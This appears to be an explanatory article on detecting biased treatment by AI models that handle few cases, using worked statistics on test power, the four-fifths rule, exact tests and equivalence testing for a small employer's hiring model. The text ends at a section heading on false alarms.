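# Detecting unequal treatment by AI models that handle few cases

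## What does it mean to test a model for bias when it handles few cases?

Bias evaluation means checking whether a model treats groups of people differently when it makes or helps make decisions that matter to them, such as who gets an interview, a loan or a place in a care programme. Its methods come mostly from statistics and work best on large numbers of cases. A national bank can compare tens of thousands of decisions by sex or ethnicity, but many organisations that use similar models have far fewer to compare. An employer may screen a couple of hundred applicants a year, with only a few dozen from the group whose treatment is in question.

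A model's provider is the organisation that built it, and its operator is the organisation that uses it on real cases. One provider may supply many operators. A use of a model is a low-volume deployment when it has too few cases, in total or in one group, for a standard test to detect a difference that matters. Operators of such deployments need to know whether low volume excuses them from evaluating the model for bias or changes how they should evaluate it.

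### An employer with 200 applicants

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose which applicants to interview. The model decides 200 cases a year, 170 from group A and 30 from group B. Over the long run, it invites 60% of group A's applicants and 45% of group B's. These are the groups' true favourable rates, where a favourable rate is the share of a group's cases that get the outcome people want. The employer never sees the true rates, only one year's decisions at a time, which vary with who happens to apply.

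| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 170 | 30 |
| True favourable rate | 60% | 45% |
| Invitations in an average year | 102 | 13.5 |
| Invitations in more than nine years out of ten | 90 to 114 | 9 to 18 |

A single invitation changes group B's observed rate by more than three percentage points and group A's by just over half a point. In most years group B's observed rate is between 30% and 60%, so in some years the two groups could, by chance, look equally successful in the employer's records. Statisticians call this variation sampling noise. The disparity is the 15-point difference between the true rates, regardless of the records for any particular year.

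### What a test may look for

The employer's gap is a difference in favourable rates between groups. The technical literature calls the absence of such a gap demographic or statistical parity. Measuring the gap requires only the decisions and each person's group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that it doesn't require knowing whether the decisions were right.

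A test may instead compare how often the model is wrong about each group. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sets out the usual measures. The false negative rate is the probability that the model gives a negative answer when the true outcome is positive, and the false positive rate is the probability that it gives a positive answer when the true outcome is negative. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that refers patients to extra care when a model puts their risk of readmission above a threshold. The model may harm a group by referring few of its members, or by missing many of the members who later return to hospital. A normal-looking referral rate can hide the second harm.

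Measures of this sort can give conflicting results for the same system. Course notes from the University of Toronto describe the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used in decisions such as bail. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not later rearrested, the score had more often marked Black defendants as high-risk. The company behind the score replied that it was equally predictive across groups, and both were right. An operator therefore has to choose which measure of bias to use before it can work out whether it has enough cases to detect that bias.

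The remaining kind of disparity occurs when a model responds differently to the same case after only the person's group, or some signal of it, changes. A counterfactual probe tests for this. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used one to test four language models on mortgage decisions. Each model received 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations twice, once with the original neighbourhood's data and once with data from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, denied 54.7% of the New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods with the original data and 34.0% after the swap. The neighbourhoods' relative incomes matched only to within a 10% tolerance, so income could explain a little of the difference, but it is very unlikely to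 explain all 20 points.

The employer's 15-point gap could have more than one cause. The model may react to something in a CV that signals group B, or group B's applicants may have less of the experience that the model rewards. In the second case, the model could treat identical CVs identically, pass every counterfactual probe, and still invite 60% of one group and 45% of the other. Whether it is fair to reward that experience then depends on the job. Hiding group membership from the model, as Agarwal and colleagues did with applicants' race, would not settle the matter either. *Classification* explains that many features, each slightly correlated with a group, can together identify it with high accuracy. A model trained on such features can therefore reconstruct the information the employer removed.

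### Reading one year's results

Suppose that this year the model invites 102 of group A's 170 applicants (60%) and 13 of group B's 30 (43%). We know what happened to these 200 people, but we are uncertain about the model's general tendency. A significance test treats this year's decisions as a sample and uses them to reason about that tendency.

The tester starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true rates are equal, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if that hypothesis were true. For this year's figures, this probability is about 9%. Before looking at the data, the tester also chooses a significance level, usually 5%, which is the risk they will accept of declaring a disparity where none exists. Since 9% is above 5%, the test does not reject the null hypothesis, and the employer will report "no significant difference".

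That phrase is easily misread because it leaves out the test's power, which is the probability that the test detects a disparity of a stated size if that disparity exists. For the employer's true gap of 15 points, the power is about one in three, so the standard test will miss the gap in about two years out of three.

A confidence interval is more informative. It is a range around the observed gap, calculated by a method that captures the true gap in a stated share of samples, usually 95%. This year's interval runs from about 3 points in group B's favour to 36 points in group A's. The data are consistent with a model that treats the groups alike and also with one that invites group A at twice group B's rate.

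*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of how audits of clinical risk models fail, lists three possible explanations when an audit finds no disparity: there is none, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The audit's output is the same in all three cases. Some measures of bias have this ambiguity built in. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a disparity that sampling noise cannot explain, which keeps developers from trying to correct noise when they train a model. But the score is zero whenever the confidence interval includes zero, so a group that the model treats equally can get the same score as a group with too little data to tell.

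Better reporting can distinguish those two. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of how language models rank people in hiring, lending and triage, set a margin of 0.067 rank positions in advance. There was enough data to exclude a penalty that large in hiring, but not in lending and triage, where the audit describes it as "neither detected nor excluded". The employer could describe its 15 points the same way.

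The choice of null hypothesis also determines who benefits when there are few cases. The usual null hypothesis is that the model is fair, so a shortage of cases favours the model. Singh and colleagues note that an organisation auditing its own system might prefer to swap the hypotheses, so that it has to show that the model is fair. With 30 cases from group B and a tolerance of, say, five points, the employer would rarely be able to show this even if its model were perfectly fair.

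### The four-fifths rule

Many evaluations skip significance tests and compare the observed rates with a fixed threshold. The best-known threshold comes from 1978 US employment guidelines, which say that federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since moved to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the ratio is widely used as a rule of thumb.

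The employer's true rates give a ratio of 45 to 60, or 0.75, so the model breaches the rule. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) cites the rule as a threshold of 0.2 on the difference between two rates, rather than their ratio. That is a different test, and the model would pass it because the employer's difference is 0.15.

Their main objection to thresholds, that a fixed threshold treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000, still holds. If the model invites 60% of group A and 14 people from group B, the observed ratio is 0.78 and the rule flags the process. With 15 people, the ratio is 0.83 and it does not. Over many years, the observed ratio would fall below four-fifths about 62% of the time, so a model that breaches the rule would appear to comply in the other 38% of years. If the model instead invited both groups at a true rate of 60%,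 the rule would still flag it for disadvantaging group B in about one year out of ten. The rule catches this employer's disparity more often than the significance test does, but it also raises about twice as many false alarms as a 5% test allows, counting only those for disadvantaging group B.

Under the guidelines, larger gaps may not count as adverse impact if they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period, or results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere.

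### What exactly is in short supply

"Too few cases" can describe different situations. The simplest is a small total. An employer that makes 200 decisions a year would need ten years to reach 2,000, and the model, the job and the applicants would all change in that time.

A deployment can also have many cases overall but few in one group. The employer has 170 applicants in group A and only 30 in group B. The small size of group B is the main limit on the test, so another thousand applicants from group A would barely help. Large datasets have the same problem when an evaluator looks at intersectional groups, which combine two or more attributes. Herlihy and colleagues worked with records of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and 6 were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Evaluators tend to leave such small groups out or merge them into a category such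 as "other", which hides harms specific to one group. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a model turns down 90% of all cases, a test at the 5% level cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 members, even if the model turns down every one of them.

Finally, there may be few cases whose correct outcome anyone knows. This limits comparisons of error rates but not of favourable rates. Roy and colleagues point out that a true positive rate, the share of real positives that a model catches, depends only on the positive cases, so the relevant sample size is the number of positives in the smaller group. If half of group B's applicants would do the job well, a comparison of false negative rates depends on just 15 people from that group a year. Worse, the employer cannot tell which 15, because it learns how the people it hires perform but not how the people the model turned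 away would have performed. The false negatives are the good candidates among those turned away, so having more applicants would not solve the problem.

### Testing the model and testing the deployment

These shortages all concern the deployment, meaning the model as this operator uses it on the people who actually apply. The model itself returns an output for any input, and a tester with access can run it as often as the budget allows. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, each language model judged 16,746 versions of applications under each of four sets of instructions. The employer would need more than eighty years to collect that many cases. A tester can also add cases when results are too imprecise, which an employer cannot do with real applicants. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* added 12,000 hiring slots for this reason, and its confidence interval shrank to less than a third of its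 original width.

Repetition alone adds little. Agarwal and colleagues set their models to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so they could learn more only by testing new cases. They built those cases from real applications, but only 44 pairs came from majority-Black neighbourhoods in California, and they advise caution about the result for those neighbourhoods. Their source files also held only applications that lenders had denied. The findings therefore describe how the models treat marginal or weak applications, and a lender whose applicants are mostly strong might see a smaller or larger gap. Singh and colleagues explain that an audit's target population is the people who will be subject to the model's predictions, and that if the tester samples from some other population, the conclusions apply to that population instead.

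The model must also be tested with the numerical settings used in practice, because the same model can select different people under different settings. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran a language model with 24 billion parameters on census records, varying the settings that operators adjust to save memory and time. In a task that classified people by employment status, a common low-precision setup selected 54% of them, while the high-precision reference selected 45%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, which turned a fail into a pass under a five-point tolerance. The pass disappeared once both setups were made to select the same number of people, so Zhang and Chu do not conclude that low precision is fairer. They also found that such reversals occurred only where the result was already too close to call, and that no verdicts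 under the four-fifths rule changed. Still, a provider that tests the model on its own servers may be testing a system that selects different people from the one the employer runs.

The final decisions also depend on the employer's instructions to the model, the employer's cut-off score and the recruiter, who overrules some recommendations. A tester can reproduce the instructions and the cut-off and run them on any number of CVs written for the test. The recruiter's habits and the mix of applicants appear only in the employer's records, which grow by 200 cases a year.

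## How large must a disparity be before an ordinary test can see it?

The employer can calculate in advance how likely its records are to reveal a gap of a given size. It would need about 675 decisions, more than three years' worth, to raise its chance of detecting the true 15-point gap from about one in three to 80%. The same calculation explains why some shortages of cases matter much more than others.

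### The sample-size formula

If a group's true favourable rate is r and the group has m cases, the observed rate varies around r with a variance of r(1 − r)/m. For group B this is 0.45 × 0.55 / 30, or about 0.0083. For group A it is 0.60 × 0.40 / 170, or about 0.0014. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.098. Chance alone therefore typically moves the employer's observed gap in one year about 10 points from the true gap.

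In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an observed gap is statistically significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is about 19 points. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would be significant only half the time. For it to be significant 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. The employer's true gap is only 1.53 standard errors from zero.

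Singh and colleagues solve this condition for the number of cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [v₁/s + v₂/(1 − s)] ÷ (d − t)²

Here n is the total number of cases, and s is the first group's share of them. The terms v₁ and v₂ are the values of r(1 − r) in the two groups. The auditor wants to detect a gap of d and will tolerate a gap of at most t, which is often zero. For the employer, group A contributes 0.24/0.85, or 0.28, to the bracket, and group B contributes 0.2475/0.15, or 1.65. Multiplying their sum by 7.85 and dividing by 0.15² gives an n of about 675.

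Group B's term is almost six times group A's because group B supplies only 15% of the cases. With 30 applicants from group B, the test would have a power of just 38% even if the number from group A were unlimited. The test needs the fewest cases when the number from each group is proportional to the square root of its v, which for the employer means almost exactly half from each. The test would then need about 340 cases instead of 675. An employer can't choose who applies, but a tester who selects or writes the cases can use this split.

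The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. A tolerance has a similar effect because it is subtracted from the gap. With a tolerance of five points, only 10 points of the 15-point gap remain, and the employer would need about 1,500 cases to show that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

Singh and colleagues ask a one-sided question, whether the disadvantaged group does worse by more than the tolerance, but they use the two-sided cutoff of 1.96, which makes their test stricter than its stated 5% level. With the one-sided cutoff of 1.645, the power of the employer's test rises from 33% to 45%, and the number of cases required falls to about 530. However, the one-sided test cannot detect a disadvantage to group A, so the employer has to choose a direction before it sees the data.

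### Why error rates need more cases

A true positive rate depends only on people whose correct outcome is positive, so Singh and colleagues divide its variance by the share of such people in the group. Suppose half of each group's applicants would do the job well, and the model invites 60% of the good candidates in group A and 45% of those in group B. The gap is still 15 points, but the employer would now need about 1,350 applicants to detect it. If only one case in 20 were positive, as with a fairly rare disease, detecting the same gap would take 20 times as many cases as it does for favourable rates.

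Singh and colleagues work through an example with a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Detecting the nine-point gap in favourable rates between White and Black respondents takes 855 cases. Detecting the 11-point gap in true positive rates takes 1,379, even though that gap is larger. Both figures assume the split between the groups that requires the fewest cases. Black respondents made up only 7% of the records, and with that share the formula gives about 3,400 cases for the gap in favourable rates.

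### What 200 decisions can detect

The table applies the same calculation to other gaps. It keeps group A's favourable rate at 60% and the groups at 170 and 30.

| True gap | Chance of detecting it in one year | Cases needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 6,100 |
| 10 points | 17% | 1,530 |
| 15 points | 33% | 675 |
| 20 points | 54% | 370 |
| 30 points | 90% | 150 |

The employer's minimum detectable disparity, the smallest gap it has at least an 80% chance of detecting in one year, is about 26 percentage points. A model that invited 60% of group A and 34% of group B would have a gap of this size.

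If the model scores each applicant before applying a cut-off, the employer can compare the groups' average scores as well as their invitation rates. Comparing scores can make a disparity easier to detect with the same number of cases, because turning a score into a yes or no discards information about how far each applicant was from the cut-off. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, comparing averages has a power of about 48%, compared with 33% for comparing invitations. But a difference in average scores doesn't always mean a difference in invitations, because score differences among applicants far from the cut-off change nobody's outcome.

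*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) compares two tests for finding groups on which a model performs worse. One repeatedly shuffles the group labels to see what chance would produce. The other orders cases by a characteristic such as age, adds up the model's errors in that order, and checks whether the running total drifts. In simulations, both kept false alarms at a satisfactory rate, but the second had more power. A more powerful test helps, but it can't make a sample of 30 people as informative as one of 170.

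### How often the four-fifths rule is wrong

The four-fifths rule doesn't avoid these difficulties, even though it involves no significance test, because it still relies on noisy data. For this employer, it misses the real disparity in 38% of years and would flag a fair model in 10%.

The employer could get almost the same error rates from a one-sided significance test at the 10% level, which would detect the real gap about 60% of the time, compared with 62% for the rule. The employer would choose the test's significance level, but the rule's false alarm rate depends on the size of the groups and how selective the model is. If the model invited only 10% of each group, group B would get three invitations on average, and one fewer would usually breach the rule. A fair model would then be flagged in about 38% of years.

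With ten times as many applicants, the rule would almost never flag the fair model that invites 60% of each group. It would still miss the employer's real disparity about 16% of the time, because the true ratio of 0.75 is close to the threshold.

*Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, published in 1979, gave a model for computing the exact probability of each kind of error when the number of people selected is fixed. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated two-stage selection with majority and minority applicants drawn from identical populations, so any flag was a false alarm.

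The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size, so the rule gives the same result for small and large samples. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule"*, illustrate the rule with selection rates of 67% for Black applicants and 90% for White applicants, which give a ratio of 0.74. If those rates came from 20 people out of 30 and 27 out of 30, a fair process would produce a gap at least this large just under 6% of the time, according to an exact test. If they came from 200 out of 300 and 270 out of 300, a fair process would almost never produce such a gap.

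The problem arose in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents discriminate. One of its 34 comparisons fell below the threshold, with a Sonnet model acting as a recruiter selecting 50.0% of applications with names typical of White men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women. The benchmark used 24 invented profiles, and its report treats the ratio as a screening statistic that "fires readily" with so few cases. The report adds that ignoring sampling error also makes the rule usable in enforcement. This is a fair point, because anyone can calculate the ratio and there is no choice of test to argue about.

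Under the 1978 guidelines, a gap that satisfies the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms" (quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, 2022). A large employer with a ratio of 0.85 could therefore still face a claim of adverse impact.

### Checking the approximation

The figures so far use a normal distribution, or bell curve, to approximate observed rates, but real counts are whole numbers. An exact calculation lists every possible pair of results, such as 101 invitations for group A and 14 for group B, and adds up the binomial probabilities of the pairs that lead to each verdict.

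| | Normal approximation | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 5% test detects the real gap | 33% | 34% |
| Four-fifths rule flags a fair model (60% for both groups) | 10% | 10% |
| Four-fifths rule misses the real gap | 38% | 38% |

The approximation is good enough for planning with these numbers, but it can mislead about a single year's result. Suppose the employer had decided beforehand to test only for a disadvantage to group B. With 102 invitations out of 170 for group A and 13 out of 30 for group B, the normal approximation gives a probability of 4.4%, which is significant at the 5% level. Fisher's exact test gives 6.7%, which is not. An operator with few cases should choose the test before looking at the data, because the choice can determine whether the result is significant.

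### Fisher's exact test and groups of four

Suppose a lender decides 200 applications and refuses 10, including all four from group B. Fisher's exact test takes the number of applicants in each group and the total number of refusals as fixed, then calculates how likely it is that all four would be refused if the ten refusals were assigned at random.

The chance that the first member of group B gets a refusal is 10 in 200. Nine refusals then remain among 199 people, so the chance for the next member is 9 in 199, followed by 8 in 198 and 7 in 197. Multiplying these gives a chance of about three in a million that all four are refused. Four people are enough for very strong evidence here because refusals were so rare for everybody else.

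If the lender had refused 120 of the 200 applications, the same calculation would give about a 13% chance of four refusals out of four, which would be unremarkable. The minimum group size for a useful test therefore depends on how unusual the outcome is, and a fixed rule such as "ignore groups below 30" would discard the lender's evidence.

Even when the probability is tiny, the size of the disparity remains uncertain, because four refusals out of four are consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from 40% to 100%. The test also assumes that the decisions are independent. If one faulty data feed caused all four refusals on the same afternoon, they count as one piece of evidence. And if an analyst tested the pattern only after noticing it, the calculated probability is too small, since the analyst might have noticed and tested some other striking pattern instead.

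For yes-or-no decisions like the employer's, Fisher's test usually has slightly less power than the ordinary test. It would detect the 15-point gap in about 32% of years, compared with 34%.

### Groups in which no result could be significant

When a model refuses most people, a test on a small group may be unable to reach significance even if the model refuses every member, which is the strongest possible evidence of disadvantage. If the model refuses a share q of everyone, the chance that it refuses all m members of a fairly treated group is q^m. The table shows when that chance drops below 5%.

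| Overall refusal rate | Chance that four out of four are refused | Smallest group that could give a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 2 |
| 40% | 2.6% | 4 |
| 60% | 13% | 6 |
| 90% | 66% | 29 |

Ferrara and colleagues call such boundaries resolution limits. For a refusal rate of 90%, they give 35 people rather than 29 because they use a different test. The table uses a one-sided exact binomial test at the 5% level, and at a true rate of 90%, the probability of 29 refusals out of 29 is 4.7%. The figure of 35 matches their Bayesian test, which starts by treating every refusal rate as equally likely and uses a two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% on each side. Under that test, 35 refusals out of 35 leave a 2.25% probability that the group's true rate is below 90%, while 34 out of 34 leave just over 2.5%.

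If the model refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs six refusals for a significant result. It needs eight if the overall rate is 40%, and nine if it is 50%. Whether seven refusals out of ten is significant therefore depends on how the model treated everybody else.

Below these sizes, the ordinary normal-based interval can also be far too narrow. In one example from census data, a group contained two girls under 18 whose recorded race was "other". The normal-based interval put their favourable rate between 19.2 and 20.4 points below everyone else's. The group's observed rate, r, was 0%, which makes the term r(1 − r) zero, so the formula treats the rate as if it were known exactly. Resampling the data, a common alternative, gave the same narrow interval, because repeated draws from two identical results always produce that result. The Bayesian interval ran from 19 points below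 to 49 points above, which much better reflects the uncertainty in a sample of two people.

Their size-adaptive test uses the normal approximation if there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both in the group and among everyone else. Otherwise it uses the Bayesian calculation, as it would for the employer, who has only 13 invitations and 17 refusals in group B. When they varied the minimum count on the census data, the number of violations detected fell from 1,159 with a minimum of 1 to 1,097 with a minimum of 20, and then hardly changed. Thirty is therefore a cautious choice for that dataset, but other data could justify a different minimum.

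*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes the same failure during model training, where a few tiny groups with rates near 0% or 100% can look like overwhelming evidence of bias. It uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how well equal and unequal rates explain the counts without dividing by an estimated variance.

### Group sizes in a clinical benchmark

The KAISEN study shows that a dataset can look large yet have too few cases in many groups to reliably detect a disparity. Roy and colleagues generated 12,000 artificial patients for each of 16 diseases and divided them in 18 ways, such as by age, by insurance, or by race and insurance together, which produced 78 groups. In the test data, the median group had 308 patients, 54 groups had fewer than 500, and the smallest had 30. In their simulations, the chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates was 9% with 500 patients per group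 and only 73% with 8,000.

Roy and colleagues calculated each minimum detectable disparity from the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group. The gaps in the table are averages across the diseases.

| Patients divided by | Positives in smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Observed gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 149 | 15 points | 3 points | 0 of 16 |
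| Age | 30 | 33 points | 11 points | 0 of 16 |
| Race | 9 | 60 points | 27 points | 11 of 16 |
| Insurance | 39 | 29 points | 51 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race and insurance | 3 | 102 points | 70 points | not tested |

The smallest groups formed by combining race and insurance could not have supported a conclusion, because the test would have needed a gap of more than 100 points, which is impossible. For age, the data could not reliably detect gaps below 33 points, so Roy and colleagues rightly refuse to treat the lack of a significant disparity in any of 16 diseases as evidence that the model is fair across ages.

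The race result shows that these minimums are rough. The observed gap was less than half the stated minimum but was still significant for 11 diseases. The minimum is based on the smallest racial group alone, while the test also uses larger groups. A gap can also be significant below the minimum, because significance requires only 1.96 standard errors and the minimum is set at 2.80.

They divide each observed gap by its minimum detectable gap and find that this ratio predicts significance much better than the raw gap does, with a rank correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.56. This follows almost from arithmetic, because the minimum detectable gap is a multiple of the standard error, which makes the ratio nearly the same as the test statistic. It is more useful to compare the minimum detectable gap with the smallest gap that would matter to patients. An operator can do this before the audit,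 while there is still time to collect more data or plan a different kind of evaluation.

### What a null result shows

If the employer finds no significant gap, as it usually will, it can at least report, "We had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 26 points or more." A manager who reads this will not take the result as proof that there is no 15-point gap.

The minimum detectable disparity describes the test before the data arrive. Once they have arrived, the number that matters is the upper end of the confidence interval, which for this year's decisions is 36 points. If the employer could not defend a gap that large, the result is not yet reassuring. A larger employer with 1,700 and 300 applicants and identical observed rates would also report "no significant difference", but its interval would extend only to about six points, so its result would be much stronger evidence against a large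 gap.

When an event has not occurred in any of the cases checked, the upper end of the range of plausible rates is easy to calculate. Suppose the employer checks all 30 of group B's applications for one serious error, such as the model misreading a foreign degree, and finds none. If the true error rate were p, the chance of 30 clean cases in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 10%. For any reasonably large number of cases, this upper limit is close to three divided by the number of cases, so statisticians call it the rule of three. Zero errors in 30 cases is consistent with a rate of up to about 10%, and zero in 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that the checker would have recognised the error.

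### Making the operator show that the gap is small

Equivalence testing swaps the hypotheses, so the operator must reject the null hypothesis that the disparity is at least as large as a stated tolerance. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, take the method from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that two medicines have the same effect in the body. They argue that an audit for compliance should put the burden of proof on the firm.

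The procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap that is too large in group A's favour and one against a gap that is too large in group B's. If each uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the tolerance. The model passes if the interval is entirely inside and fails if it is entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information". Huang and Hooker say this is not a pass and should lead to collecting more data or taking another step agreed in advance.

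For this year's decisions, the employer's 90% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about 1 to 33 points. With a tolerance of five points, the verdict is "insufficient information". Even if both observed rates were exactly 60%, the interval would extend 16 points on either side of zero. A fair model would need about 6,400 decisions, or 32 years' worth, to have an 80% chance of passing.

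A looser tolerance makes the test easier to pass. Huang and Hooker show how to use the four-fifths ratio as the tolerance, so that a model passes if the whole interval for the ratio between the groups' rates lies between 0.80 and 1.25. If both observed rates were 60%, the employer's interval would run from 0.77 to 1.30, and the model would narrowly fail. A fair model would need about 900 decisions for an 80% chance of passing, which would still take four and a half years. The standard is also much weaker, since a ratio of 0.80 allows a 12-point gap when the better-treated group has a rate of 60%.

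The method can reach a conclusion when data are plentiful. Huang and Hooker applied it to car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers across 923 zip codes, and all 34 insurers failed. After adjustment for risk and location, quotes were between $34 and $158 a year higher in zip codes with mostly non-White residents. The quotes were for a single driver profile, and the insurance industry has disputed the measure of risk, so this is better evidence that the test can reach a conclusion than that each insurer discriminates.

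An operator may instead want to know whether a gap is large enough to act on. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) starts from the null hypothesis that the disparity is within a tolerance, and develops one test for certifying violations and another for screening. Certifying a violation requires strong evidence because a false accusation is harmful. Screening should catch problems early, so it accepts more false alarms near the tolerance in return for fewer misses. The guarantees for both tests hold as the number of cases grows without limit, so they offer less assurance for a group of 30.

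The employer could not use this year's data to certify that the gap exceeds five points, since the lower end of the interval is only about one. It could still use the data for screening, with a one-sided test at the 20% level against a gap of zero. With this test, it would investigate a fair model in one year out of five and catch the real 15-point gap in three years out of four. That is probably worthwhile if an investigation means a day spent rereading applications, but if it means suspending the model, the employer may want stronger evidence first.

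### Why significant results from weak tests exaggerate

In years when the employer's test gives a significant result, the observed gap will be larger than the true one. The true gap is 15 points, but the test requires an observed gap of about 19, so a result is significant only when chance has widened the gap. The significant results would show an average gap of about 26 points, 1.7 times the true gap.

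The exaggeration is worse for smaller disparities. If the true gap were five points, the significant results in group A's favour would average about 24 points, nearly five times the true gap. About one significant result in twelve would wrongly suggest that the model disadvantages group A. If the true gap were 20 points, the average would be 27. A significant result from this test therefore looks much the same whether the true gap is five points or 20, so the employer should not use the size of the measured gap to decide how serious the problem is or how much to adjust the model.

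The same effect can make a useless remedy look successful. Suppose the employer finds a significant gap of 26 points, rewrites its instructions to the model, and tests again a year later. If the new instructions changed nothing, the expected gap would be the true 15 points, an apparent improvement of 11 points, and the second test would probably find no significant difference.

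## What are the arguments for and against exempting low-volume systems?

The employer with 200 applicants a year might reasonably ask a regulator to exempt it from a test that misses a real 15-point gap in about two years out of three and exaggerates the gap when it does find it. The employer could argue that its model affects few people, that the result will probably be inconclusive, and that a false alarm could push it into changing a fair model. It could add that the test needs sensitive personal data and costs a small employer far more per applicant than a large one. Each of these arguments has some truth in it, but most of them support a cheaper or different evaluation rather than none.

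### The model affects few people

A 15-point gap means about 4.5 fewer interviews a year for group B at this employer. At an employer with a hundred times as many applicants, it would mean 450 fewer, so a regulator that can examine only a few systems should start with the larger employers. But an applicant who misses out on an interview loses just as much at a small employer as at a large one.

The number of cases is also a poor guide to total harm, because some decisions matter much more than others. In Amsterdam, officials who investigate a welfare applicant can request bank records, summon the person to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Two hundred needless investigations may do more harm than 2,000 missed job interviews.

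A model can also handle few cases for each operator but many overall. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes it as common for many clients to buy the same model and each evaluate it only on their own data. If 50 employers like ours used one model with the same 15-point gap, group B would lose about 225 interviews a year. An exemption based on each employer's volume would exempt all 50 from checking for the gap. Someone from group B who applied to ten of these employers would face the same disadvantage at each one.

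A threshold would also give operators a reason to divide their deployments. If a rule exempted any deployment with fewer than 500 cases a year, a company with 2,000 applicants could set up a separate screening tool for each of ten departments, and every tool would be exempt. This could happen even if the company wasn't trying to avoid the rule, since departments often want their own instructions and cut-offs. A regulator could prevent this by counting all the cases that a company runs through the same underlying model. It could still analyse each department separately, because the disparities may differ between departments.

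This premise is partly correct. Total harm should affect how much an operator spends on evaluation, but the number of cases is only one factor in that harm.

### The result will probably be inconclusive

A weak test is worth running if its result could change what the employer does. Suppose a 15-point gap does $20,000 of harm in a year, and a thorough review that would find and fix it costs $4,000. These figures are invented, but only their ratio affects the decision. The review is worth paying for if the chance of a gap is above 4,000/20,000, or 20%.

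Suppose the employer initially puts that chance at 10%, with a fair model as the only alternative. Without a test, it would skip the review and accept an expected harm of $2,000. It could instead use the one-sided screening test at the 20% level, which flags a fair model one year in five and a model with the gap three years in four. Among 1,000 such employers, the test would flag 75 of the 100 models with the gap and 180 of the 900 fair ones. A flag therefore raises the chance of a gap to 75 in 255, or 29%, which is enough to justify a review.

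If every flagged employer pays for a review, the average cost is $1,020. The test misses 25 of the 1,000, which adds an average of $500 in harm. The total of $1,520 is $480 less than the expected harm without a test. This saving is the value of information, the most an employer should be willing to pay for the test.

| Chance of a gap before the test | Chance after a flag | Chance after no flag | Value of the test |
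|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 0.6% | $0 (no review either way) |
| 10% | 29% | 3% | $480 |
| 20% | 48% | 7% | $1,760 |
| 50% | 79% | 24% | $0 (review either way) |

With these costs, the test can change the decision only if the employer's initial estimate of the chance of a real gap is between about 6% and 44%. An employer that starts at 2% would not pay for a review even after a flag, and one that starts at 50% should go straight to the review. Between about 6% and 44%, a test most statisticians would call underpowered is still useful. The usual two-sided 5% test would be worth less, about $350, to the employer that starts at 10%, because it misses too many real gaps.

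Whether the test is worthwhile also depends on its cost. If the employer already has the applicants' groups on file, the calculation takes an hour or two and is worth doing. If it would have to spend $2,000 collecting that information, one year's result would not justify the cost at any starting point in the table. The data might still be worth collecting over several years, and an employer that keeps no records will never have enough data for a stronger test.

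Volume matters in this calculation. With 40 applicants a year, the gap would do a fifth of the harm, or $4,000, so a $4,000 review could at best break even. A test result could then change the decision only if the harm would continue for several years or the employer could find a cheaper review. But if each wrongful decision did five times as much harm, the review would again be worthwhile when the chance of a gap was above 20%, although the test would be weaker with so few cases.

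The employer may also get the answer wrong because it pays for the test while the applicants suffer most of the harm. If it counts only its own costs, such as the risk of a lawsuit, it may decide that a test is worthless when it is worth $1,760 to everyone involved. So the premise holds for some operators, but it is risky to let each operator decide whether it applies.

### False alarms lead to needless changes

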